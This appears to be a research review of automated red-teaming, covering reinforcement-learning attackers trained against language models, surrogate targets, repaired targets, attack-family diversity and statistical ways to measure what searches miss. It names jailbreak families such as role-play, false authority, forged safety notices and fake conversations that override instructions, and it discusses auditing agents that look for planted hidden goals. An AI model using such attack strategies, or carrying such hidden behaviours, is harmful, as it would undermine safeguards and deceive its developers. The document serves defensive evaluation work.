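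Before submitting an attack, the attacker can test drafts with a tool that runs each one on the target and returns the target's response, often with the probability of each token. Automated checks give the attacker zero reward if its final version breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, the target continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns reward if it resists and finishes the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

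The final attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model.

Trying out draft attacks lets the attacker treat each target differently. Suppose a specialised attack always works on one of nine targets and never on the others, while a general attack works 30% of the time on all nine. An attacker that can't tell the targets apart learns the general attack, as it would with summed rewards, but one that can probe its target can recognise the one with the special weakness and use the specialised attack there.

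Training against a group of targets helps the attacker learn attacks that work only on the real target if that target is in the group, because such an attack earns full reward whenever the attacker faces that target. If the real target isn't in the group, the attacker can still probe it after training. When every draft fails, the target's token probabilities may show which draft brought it closest to complying. But many commercial services don't provide those probabilities, and the attacker can only try the kinds of attack it still writes after training.

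### What OpenAI compared

The researchers also trained attackers against targets that did not learn. These attackers did well mainly on the target they had trained against and were more likely to collapse into a few strategies. This is close to a direct test of whether fixed targets cause narrowing, but the researchers mark the results as "not shown" and give no numbers. They also report, again without numbers, that their early self-play runs with a single target often collapsed. If both descriptions are right, a target that learns isn't enough to prevent narrowing, and variety among targets matters too.

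In another test, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed targets, and the researchers replayed the attacks it had found on each target against the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to find each target's particular weaknesses. However, attacks would also fail to transfer if some targets were more robust than others. The evidence for specialisation would be clearer if, for some pair of targets, some attacks found on each failed on the other.

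The researchers also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT models it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The researchers don't state the underlying success rates. A higher average success rate also doesn't show that the older models share all of the newer ones' weaknesses. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks work on a newer model and 78 work on an older one. As many as 22 of the 40 could fail on the older model.

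In a smaller self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at beating nearly every version of the target, old or new, so the attacker had not lost its general ability to beat older targets. It may still have dropped some old strategies, because one stronger new strategy could produce the same result.

The researchers judge the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, and they report strong diversity even within one scenario. But three of their test collections come from training runs that each specialised in one kind of attack: text that imitates the target's own reasoning, fake conversations that override its instructions, and short prompts that exploit ambiguous rules. OpenAI could cover all three by combining runs, but a tester who can afford only one run can't do that.

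An attacker trained on fixed targets can also work on other models, as Yin and colleagues found.

### Repairing the target between rounds

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) repaired a single target several times during training. They trained the attacker as a GFlowNet, a method that aims to produce prompts in proportion to a score rather than only the best ones. Ideally, this gives the same result as training with a KL penalty, but in practice GFlowNet attackers still tended to settle on a few easy kinds of prompt.

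The attacker trained for 5,000 steps, in five rounds of 1,000. Between rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the target to refuse all the successful prompts found so far, reset the attacker to its starting point, and cleared its memory of earlier attempts. After the last round, they trained a final attacker to imitate the successful prompts from every round.

Resetting the attacker at the start of each round keeps strategies from becoming too rare to relearn, because the attacker returns to its original mix of strategies. But it also loses the skill it has gained, so it might earn no reward on a well-defended target.

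To compare methods, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each target on 1,024 prompts from Active Attacks and another on 1,024 from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker. They then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Target | Active Attacks against the copy repaired with GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet against the copy repaired with Active Attacks prompts |
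|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

Repairs based on Active Attacks blocked nearly everything the ordinary attacker produced, while repairs based on the ordinary attacker let many prompts through. This is good evidence that Active Attacks found a broader set of prompts. However, the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 37 percentage points in the middle column.

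In its abstract, *Active Attacks* (ICML 2026) presents the first row as an improvement "from 0.07% to 31.28%", or more than 400-fold. The two figures measure opposite match-ups, not the same attack before and after a change. The ratio also depends heavily on the smaller figure, and on Llama it would be infinite.

Changing the attacker's learning objective can also produce such a result. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes one such change. Its prompts succeeded 22.53% of the time against a target repaired with ordinary GFlowNet prompts, while ordinary GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.03% of the time against a target repaired with Stable-GFlowNet prompts. Some of the benefit of Active Attacks might also come from resetting the attacker, which testers could check by resetting it at the same points without repairing the target.

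The targets were also much easier to attack than those that call for a surrogate. Before any repairs, the four targets resisted an average of only 3.45% of the ordinary attacker's prompts. The prompts were plain questions of at most 20 tokens, and the researchers measured variety partly by subject, such as privacy or hate. An attacker could cover many subjects with a single jailbreak strategy, so the study provides little evidence about attack families.

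### Does repair prevent narrowing or delay it?

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a Qwen attacker with 14 billion parameters against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In one run the target stayed fixed. In another, after every second attacker update, Tava trained the target to refuse recent successful attacks.

The table shows how much variety each attacker kept, measured as the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same request. The untrained attacker scores 1. Success rates in both cases are for single attempts on the original, unrepaired target.

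| | Fixed target | Repaired target |
|---|---|---|
| Variety after 12 updates | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Variety after 24 updates | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 61.1% | 50.0% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 67.3% | 83.7% |

Repair delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. By the end, at least 80% of the training attacks in each run began with the same four words. Tava ran each setup only once, and the two runs already differed before the first repair, so some of the early gap may be chance.

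The repairs may have been too light to make the attacker change strategy. Each one used at most 64 successful attacks and about 12 training steps. Attacks that resembled a recent success worked about 13 percentage points more often than other attacks, and this advantage did not shrink detectably after a repair. Even against the repaired target, the attacker's success rate reached 57% to 65% in the last four updates. Yun and colleagues repaired their targets for 200 steps at a time, with much larger batches, and also reset the attacker. A repair may need to block a strategy almost completely before the attacker looks for another, but comparing the two studies can't test this because they differ in too many other ways.

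An earlier study, Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), describes three runs with a repaired target, in which each attacker kept only 61% to 63% of its original variety. Attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In the final update, their share was 79%, 63% and 32% in the three runs. The runs used the same models and settings but different random seeds and training requests. A tester who trains one attacker with a surrogate and one without could therefore see a large difference in attack proportions that the surrogate did not cause.

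In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), self-play kept attacks more varied than training the attacker alone, where attacks became steadily less varied. But self-play without written reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so the benefit also depends on whether the attacker reasons in writing.

### Attacks that work only on the repaired target

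Each repair makes the target less like the model the testers set out to examine. The next table gives invented success rates for five attack families. The attacker learns the most successful family in each of three rounds.

| Attack family | Original target | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| False authority | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| Fictional setting | 5% | 0% | 0% |
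| Disguised text | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Forged safety notice | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The attacker finds role-play, then false authority, then the forged safety notice. Without repairs, it might have found only role-play, so the repairs revealed one more weakness of the original target, false authority. But the forged notice works only because the repairs trained the target to trust anything that looks like a safety policy. The attacker also pursues the forged notice instead of disguised text, which does work on the original.

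The fictional setting shows the opposite problem. It resembles role-play, so the first repair blocks it before the attacker has learned it. This is a benefit if the developer releases the repaired model, but if the original model is already in use, the repair has kept the testers from finding one of its weaknesses.

The proportions are wrong too. If each round contributes the same number of prompts, each of the three families found makes up a third of the collection, even though their success rates on the original target are 40%, 10% and 0%. Testers can correct much of this by replaying every prompt on the original. That would remove the forged notice and show that role-play is the larger weakness, but it wouldn't recover the two families that the attacker never found.

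In Yun and colleagues' results, at most about one in nine of the final attacker's prompts worked only on repaired targets. On average, 11.25% of that attacker's prompts failed on the original targets, compared with 3.45% of the ordinary attacker's. The true share is probably smaller, since some of the prompts that failed may not have worked on any version. The average could still hide a much higher failure rate in the last round. If that round supplied a fifth of the prompts and all the failures, more than half of its prompts would fail on the original targets.

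Other results also suggest that attackers don't learn mainly the quirks of repaired models. In Tava's comparison, the attacker trained on the repaired target was more successful against the original than the one trained on the original throughout. *DACE* (2026) describes an attacker that trained alongside changing open-weight targets. On two commercial models it had never attacked, it beat its untrained counterpart by 4.06 to 10.94 percentage points with each of four search methods.

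If a repaired target resists the attacker it trained with, that isn't good evidence that it is robust in general. In *MAGIC* (2026), a trained attacker did much better than an untrained one against ordinary models, but that advantage largely disappeared against the target it had trained with, where the untrained attacker sometimes did slightly better. A tester would therefore learn little more about that target from the trained attacker than from an untrained one.

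A target can look more robust than it is. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a Go program that researchers repeatedly trained against opponents built to exploit it. The final version beat all eight earlier opponents, but a newly trained opponent won more than 60% of its games when the program searched only briefly before each move. The researchers think some intermediate versions looked more robust only because the opponents trained against them got stuck during training.

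OpenAI's models may show the same pattern. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that direct injections, which come from the user instead of a document, now succeed against GPT-5.6-Sol in just 0.05% of the attacker's attempts. Yet the much smaller attackers that Yin and colleagues trained often succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. These results come from different models and tests, and the attacker trained on Terra rarely succeeded on Sol. Still, developers should test a repaired model with a new attacker as well as the one that helped to repair it.

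### Costs and access

| Approach | Access needed | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several fixed targets | Sending prompts and reading responses | Enough attempts on every target |
| Several targets that also learn | Ability to train each of those targets | Training the targets as well as the attacker |
| One target with periodic repairs | Ability to fine-tune the target or a copy | 5.76% more training time in Active Attacks |
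| Replaying the attacks on the original target | Sending prompts and reading responses | One more set of attempts |

Active Attacks adds little time to a run because repairs need no new attempts from the attacker. On the smallest target, they added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes. On a well-defended target, the resets would probably add more time than the repairs, because the attacker would have to get its first reward again in each round. Testers could start from a weakened copy and repair that instead, but they would then have to replay the attacks on the real target, which has been neither weakened nor repaired.

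Using a group of fixed targets requires the least access, and testers can include the real target even if they can only send it prompts. Outsiders can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal to prevent misuse.

Testers who can't fine-tune the target can discourage repetition by changing the reward. Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks that differed from earlier attempts. Because the target stays unchanged, the attacker can't learn attacks that work only on a repaired model, but the testers have to define what counts as different. Repairing the target lowers the reward for whatever it has learned to refuse, without anyone having to name the strategy.

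## How could the distortion be measured?

Two searches with similar success rates can find different weaknesses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that investigates other models for hidden behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 30.9% when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool. With the transcripts, its successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs on models that defer to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 out of 64 on models that withhold information to protect animals.

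Equal average success rates can also hide differences between prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models at several settings of randomness. At most settings, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time on average, but more randomness spread the successes over more prompts, so a larger share of prompts succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Testers therefore need to give every attacker the same number of tries before comparing them.

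### Four measures of distortion

Suppose one attacker trains only on the real target and another only on a weakened copy. Each then makes 1,000 attempts on the real target and succeeds 100 times. The testers also replay the first attacker's successful prompts on the copy. The numbers are invented, and the five families in the table are the real target's only known weaknesses.

| Attack family | Successes after direct training | Successes after training on the copy | Direct attacker's successes that fail on the copy |
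|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| False authority | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| Fictional setting | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Disguised text | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Request split into parts | 0 | 10 | – |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 30 |

Both attackers have a success rate of 10%. Four other measures show how they differ:

- **Share of known vulnerabilities found.** The directly trained attacker finds four of the five families (80%), and the attacker trained on the copy finds three (60%).
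- **Overlap of families.** This is the number of families that both attackers find, divided by the number that either finds, also known as the Jaccard index. Here it is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.
- **Distance between family distributions.** Testers add up the differences between the two attackers' shares and halve the total: (50 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 60 percentage points. To match the direct attacker's proportions, 60 of the other attacker's 100 successes would have to move to a different family.
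- **Rate of target-only attacks.** Of the 100 prompts that the direct attacker used successfully, 30 fail on the copy, so the rate is 30%.

The last column also helps explain the gaps. Most disguised-text attacks fail on the copy, so an attacker trained on it got almost no reward for them. The attacker could have learned fictional-setting attacks, since most of them work on the copy, but it narrowed to other families.

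Some of the distance is always due to chance. Two samples of 100 successes, both drawn with the direct attacker's proportions, would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Separate training runs differ by much more, as Tava's three runs with a repaired target did. Testers should compare the distance between two training methods with the distance between repeated runs of the same method.

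Published studies seldom report these measures. AUTO-RT's similarity scores, for example, don't show which strategies are missing. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does report how many of six threat categories an attacker succeeds in under a fixed query budget, and how often the attacker's findings can be reproduced. But with only six categories, two attackers could get the same score using quite different strategies.

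### The missing baseline

Testers usually can't fill in the direct-training column, because direct training fails on the targets that call for a surrogate. Even the roughly 5,100 failed attempts at each of Burzyński and colleagues' hardest requests show only that the attacker's success rate was below about 0.06% (with 95% confidence), not which attack families would work.

One solution is to study targets on which direct training also works, such as gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues already have attackers trained on that model both directly and through a curriculum. An easy first test would be to sort the successful prompts from both sets of attackers into families and compare them. This test may understate the distortion on harder targets, where the attacker depends on the surrogate for longer.

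Testers can also replace the trained baseline with a much larger direct search. If a family makes up one in a thousand of an attacker's prompts and works 1% of the time, it produces about one success in 100,000 attempts. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 300,000 attempts, roughly 12 times as many as one of Burzyński and colleagues' single-request training runs. At about $50 per run, the search might cost around $600 per request. Testers should spread it over several untrained attackers and collections of human-written jailbreaks, because more attempts won't reveal a family that the attacker never writes.

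Both approaches can give only a partial list of the target's weaknesses, so testers who need a complete list have to plant the weaknesses themselves.

### How many planted flaws do auditors find?

Anthropic tested several auditing agents this way in 2025. Its red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another agent found a hidden goal in only 13% of runs, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies of this agent and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

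Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Their agent had ten guesses per run, and with the best tool it found the behaviour 58.0% of the time. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A high score on planted flaws may therefore mean only that the flaws were easy to find.

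The same study shows how an aid can narrow a search. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it probed the target about a third as often as in runs without Petri. In half of the runs with Petri's summaries, it used its probes to test ideas from the summaries. This resembles the distortion at issue here, since help with some weaknesses drew the agent away from others, although Petri is not a surrogate target and the agent was not learning from a reward.

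Measuring the distortion also requires counting false findings. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and added eight models without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, but 15% of the checkable problems it reported were not in the model. Liu and Yang set the list of flaws and the judging rules before any run, which red-teamers could also do. A simple search program they wrote found all 24 flaws, so the test was easier than its medical subject might suggest.

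Those three studies mostly planted one flaw per model, whereas a real target has many weaknesses. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), auditors checking records with two defects reported exactly one in 62–100% of tasks, although the instructions did not explicitly ask for several findings. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which tested searches for security flaws in C code, the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files with one flaw but 39% in files with nine. A test with a single planted weakness could greatly overstate the share of a real target's weaknesses that an attacker would find.

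None of these studies trained an attacker on a surrogate, but testers could adapt the method. They could train a model to refuse harmless mathematics questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did, then train it to answer questions written in any of a dozen chosen disguises, each with its own success rate. They would then know every attack that works and how often it succeeds. A program could mark the answers, and nobody would have to handle hazardous content. The testers could then remove the refusals from a copy of the model and check which disguises the copy still answers and how often.

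Anthropic cautions that planted behaviours may not be representative of natural ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that make planted behaviours easier to find. Attackers may also discover weaknesses that the model already had, so testers need an unaltered copy of the model to tell these from the planted ones.

### Estimating what every search missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. Software engineers adopted it decades ago to estimate how many defects their inspections had missed, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. Red-teamers could treat two searches as the two catches and attack families as the animals. If the searches find *n*₁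 and *n*₂ families and have *m* in common, then

estimated number of families = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose a target is vulnerable to 50 families. One search finds 20 of them, or 40%, and another finds 15. If the searches are independent, about 40% of the 15 families, or six, should also be among the 20. The estimate is then 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50, which matches the true number.

Now suppose both attackers trained on the same surrogate, and it steered them towards the same 25 families. The search that finds 20 families covers 80% of the families either attacker can find, so about 12 of the other search's 15 will be among those 20. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25.

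| | Independent searches | Searches steered by one surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Families in common | 6 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 25 |
| Families found by at least one search | 29 | 23 |
| Apparent share found | 58% | 92% |
| True share found | 58% | 46% |

The steered searches find fewer families but look far more complete. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of disease cases from overlapping registers. If a case on one register is more likely to be on the other, the estimate is too low and reporting looks more complete than it is, as *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* explains. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because testing whether two depend on each other requires a third. A third attacker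 trained on the same surrogate wouldn't help, since all three would miss the same families.

An estimate may become unreliable without its interval widening much. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log. In one simulation, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that one of the three records could not capture. The 95% intervals then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, but they were barely wider than before.

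Theodoro's live test suggests adding a different kind of observation. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs when it used two activity logs and a record of the system's final state, but in only 10 when it used the logs alone. The final-state record was a different kind of observation from the logs, so it didn't fail whenever they did. In red-teaming, human testers or a collection of existing jailbreaks could provide this additional evidence alongside a surrogate-trained attacker.

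Even independent searches give rough estimates when the counts are this small. In the example with 50 families, the overlap would be four or less, or eight or more, about a third of the time by chance alone. An overlap of four gives an estimate of 75, and eight gives 37.5. Inconsistent labels raise the estimate. If the testers give two of the six shared families different names in the two searches, the overlap falls to four and the estimate rises to 75. Ecologists see the same error when faulty genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

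Families also differ in how hard they are to find. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), auditing models from three companies looked for five planted defects and found nearly the same ones. The only defects any of them missed were the two the researchers expected to be hardest. This is some evidence against blind spots specific to one company's models, but if all the searches favour the easy families, they overlap too much, and the total estimated from that overlap is too low.

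Testers with a single attacker can use a related method from *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species and estimates how many remain unseen from the number found only once or twice. They should freeze the attacker before collecting these counts, because otherwise the counts would combine attacks from different versions of it. The estimate covers only the attack families that this attacker writes.

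Researchers still don't know how far to trust such estimates in software testing. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to check them on generated programs whose right answer is known. On real programs, they plan to vary how they group the tests, because a reliable estimate should stay about the same. Red-teamers could do both, using targets with planted weaknesses in place of the generated programs.

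Capture-recapture may be more useful for detecting a surrogate's influence than for counting families. Testers could train several attackers on one surrogate and several on unrelated surrogates, then compare the family counts estimated from pairs of attackers within each group. If pairs that share a surrogate consistently give lower estimates, the surrogate is probably steering attackers towards the same families. This comparison doesn't require a directly trained attacker.

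### A decisive experiment

To separate the surrogate's influence from ordinary mode collapse, testers need attackers that differ only in the model they trained against. One target should be an open-weight model that attackers can successfully train against directly. The other should have at least a dozen planted weaknesses, only some of which should survive in the weakened copy.

| Group of attackers | Trained against | Training runs per target |
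|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | 0 |
| Direct | Real target | 10 |
| Combined reward | Real target and weakened copy together | 10 |
| Curriculum | Weakened copies, then the real target | 10 |
| Weakened copy only | Copy with the refusal-removing adapter at 20%, 60% or 100% strength | 30 |
| Weaker model only | A separate, less robust model | 10 |

Burzyński and colleagues spent about $200 on each run that trained one attacker on several requests. At that price, the 70 runs would cost about $14,000 per target, plus the cost of the final tests and labelling.

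**Query budgets.** Every training run should make the same total number of attempts, whichever model answers them. The direct attackers will then have made more attempts on the real target than the curriculum attackers, so the testers should save each direct attacker at intervals and also compare the curriculum attackers with a saved version that had made equally many attempts on the real target. After training, every attacker, including the untrained one, gets the same number of attempts on the real target. The testers then replay each successful prompt 20 times on the real target and on every surrogate to measure the rate of target-only attacks.

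Three runs per group, as in many of the studies so far, would be too few. If a family's final share of the successes varies between runs as much as one family's did across Tava's three, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would be about ±54 percentage points with three runs per group and about ±22 points with ten.

Comparing the three adapter strengths shows whether more weakening causes more distortion. If the distance from the direct attackers grows steadily with adapter strength, chance is an unlikely explanation. A weakly edited copy might refuse so often that the attacker learns nothing, so the testers should also record the attacker's success rate on the copy.

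The testers should define the attack families before training starts, at both a broad and a narrow level, because broader families make any two attackers look more alike. They should then mix the successful prompts from all the groups and remove anything that shows which group each came from. Two people should label each prompt independently, and some prompts should appear twice to show how often a person labels the same prompt differently.

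**Judge errors.** A judge can create a difference between attackers that doesn't exist. If α is the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge accepts and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is on average

*h*α + *f*(1 − α)

In one example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

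False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge marks as successful 90% of the real successes and 2% of the failures. The measured success rate is then 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false. If most of the false successes come from disguised text, perhaps because the target responds to it with confused answers that look technical, the testers will record a weakness that the target doesn't have.

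Burzyński and colleagues had five other models rescore a sample of their results. Their success-or-failure verdicts matched those of the original judge, gpt-oss-120b, in 77.7% to 89.6% of cases, and the original judge matched its own earlier verdicts in 92.9%. When gpt-oss-120b was also the target, all five other judges were stricter than it was. The experiment should therefore use a judge that is neither the target nor a copy of it. People should check a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from every group and family, so that the testers can estimate *h* and *f* separately for each group and family and correct the counts. On the planted target, a program can mark the mathematics answers against the known solutions.
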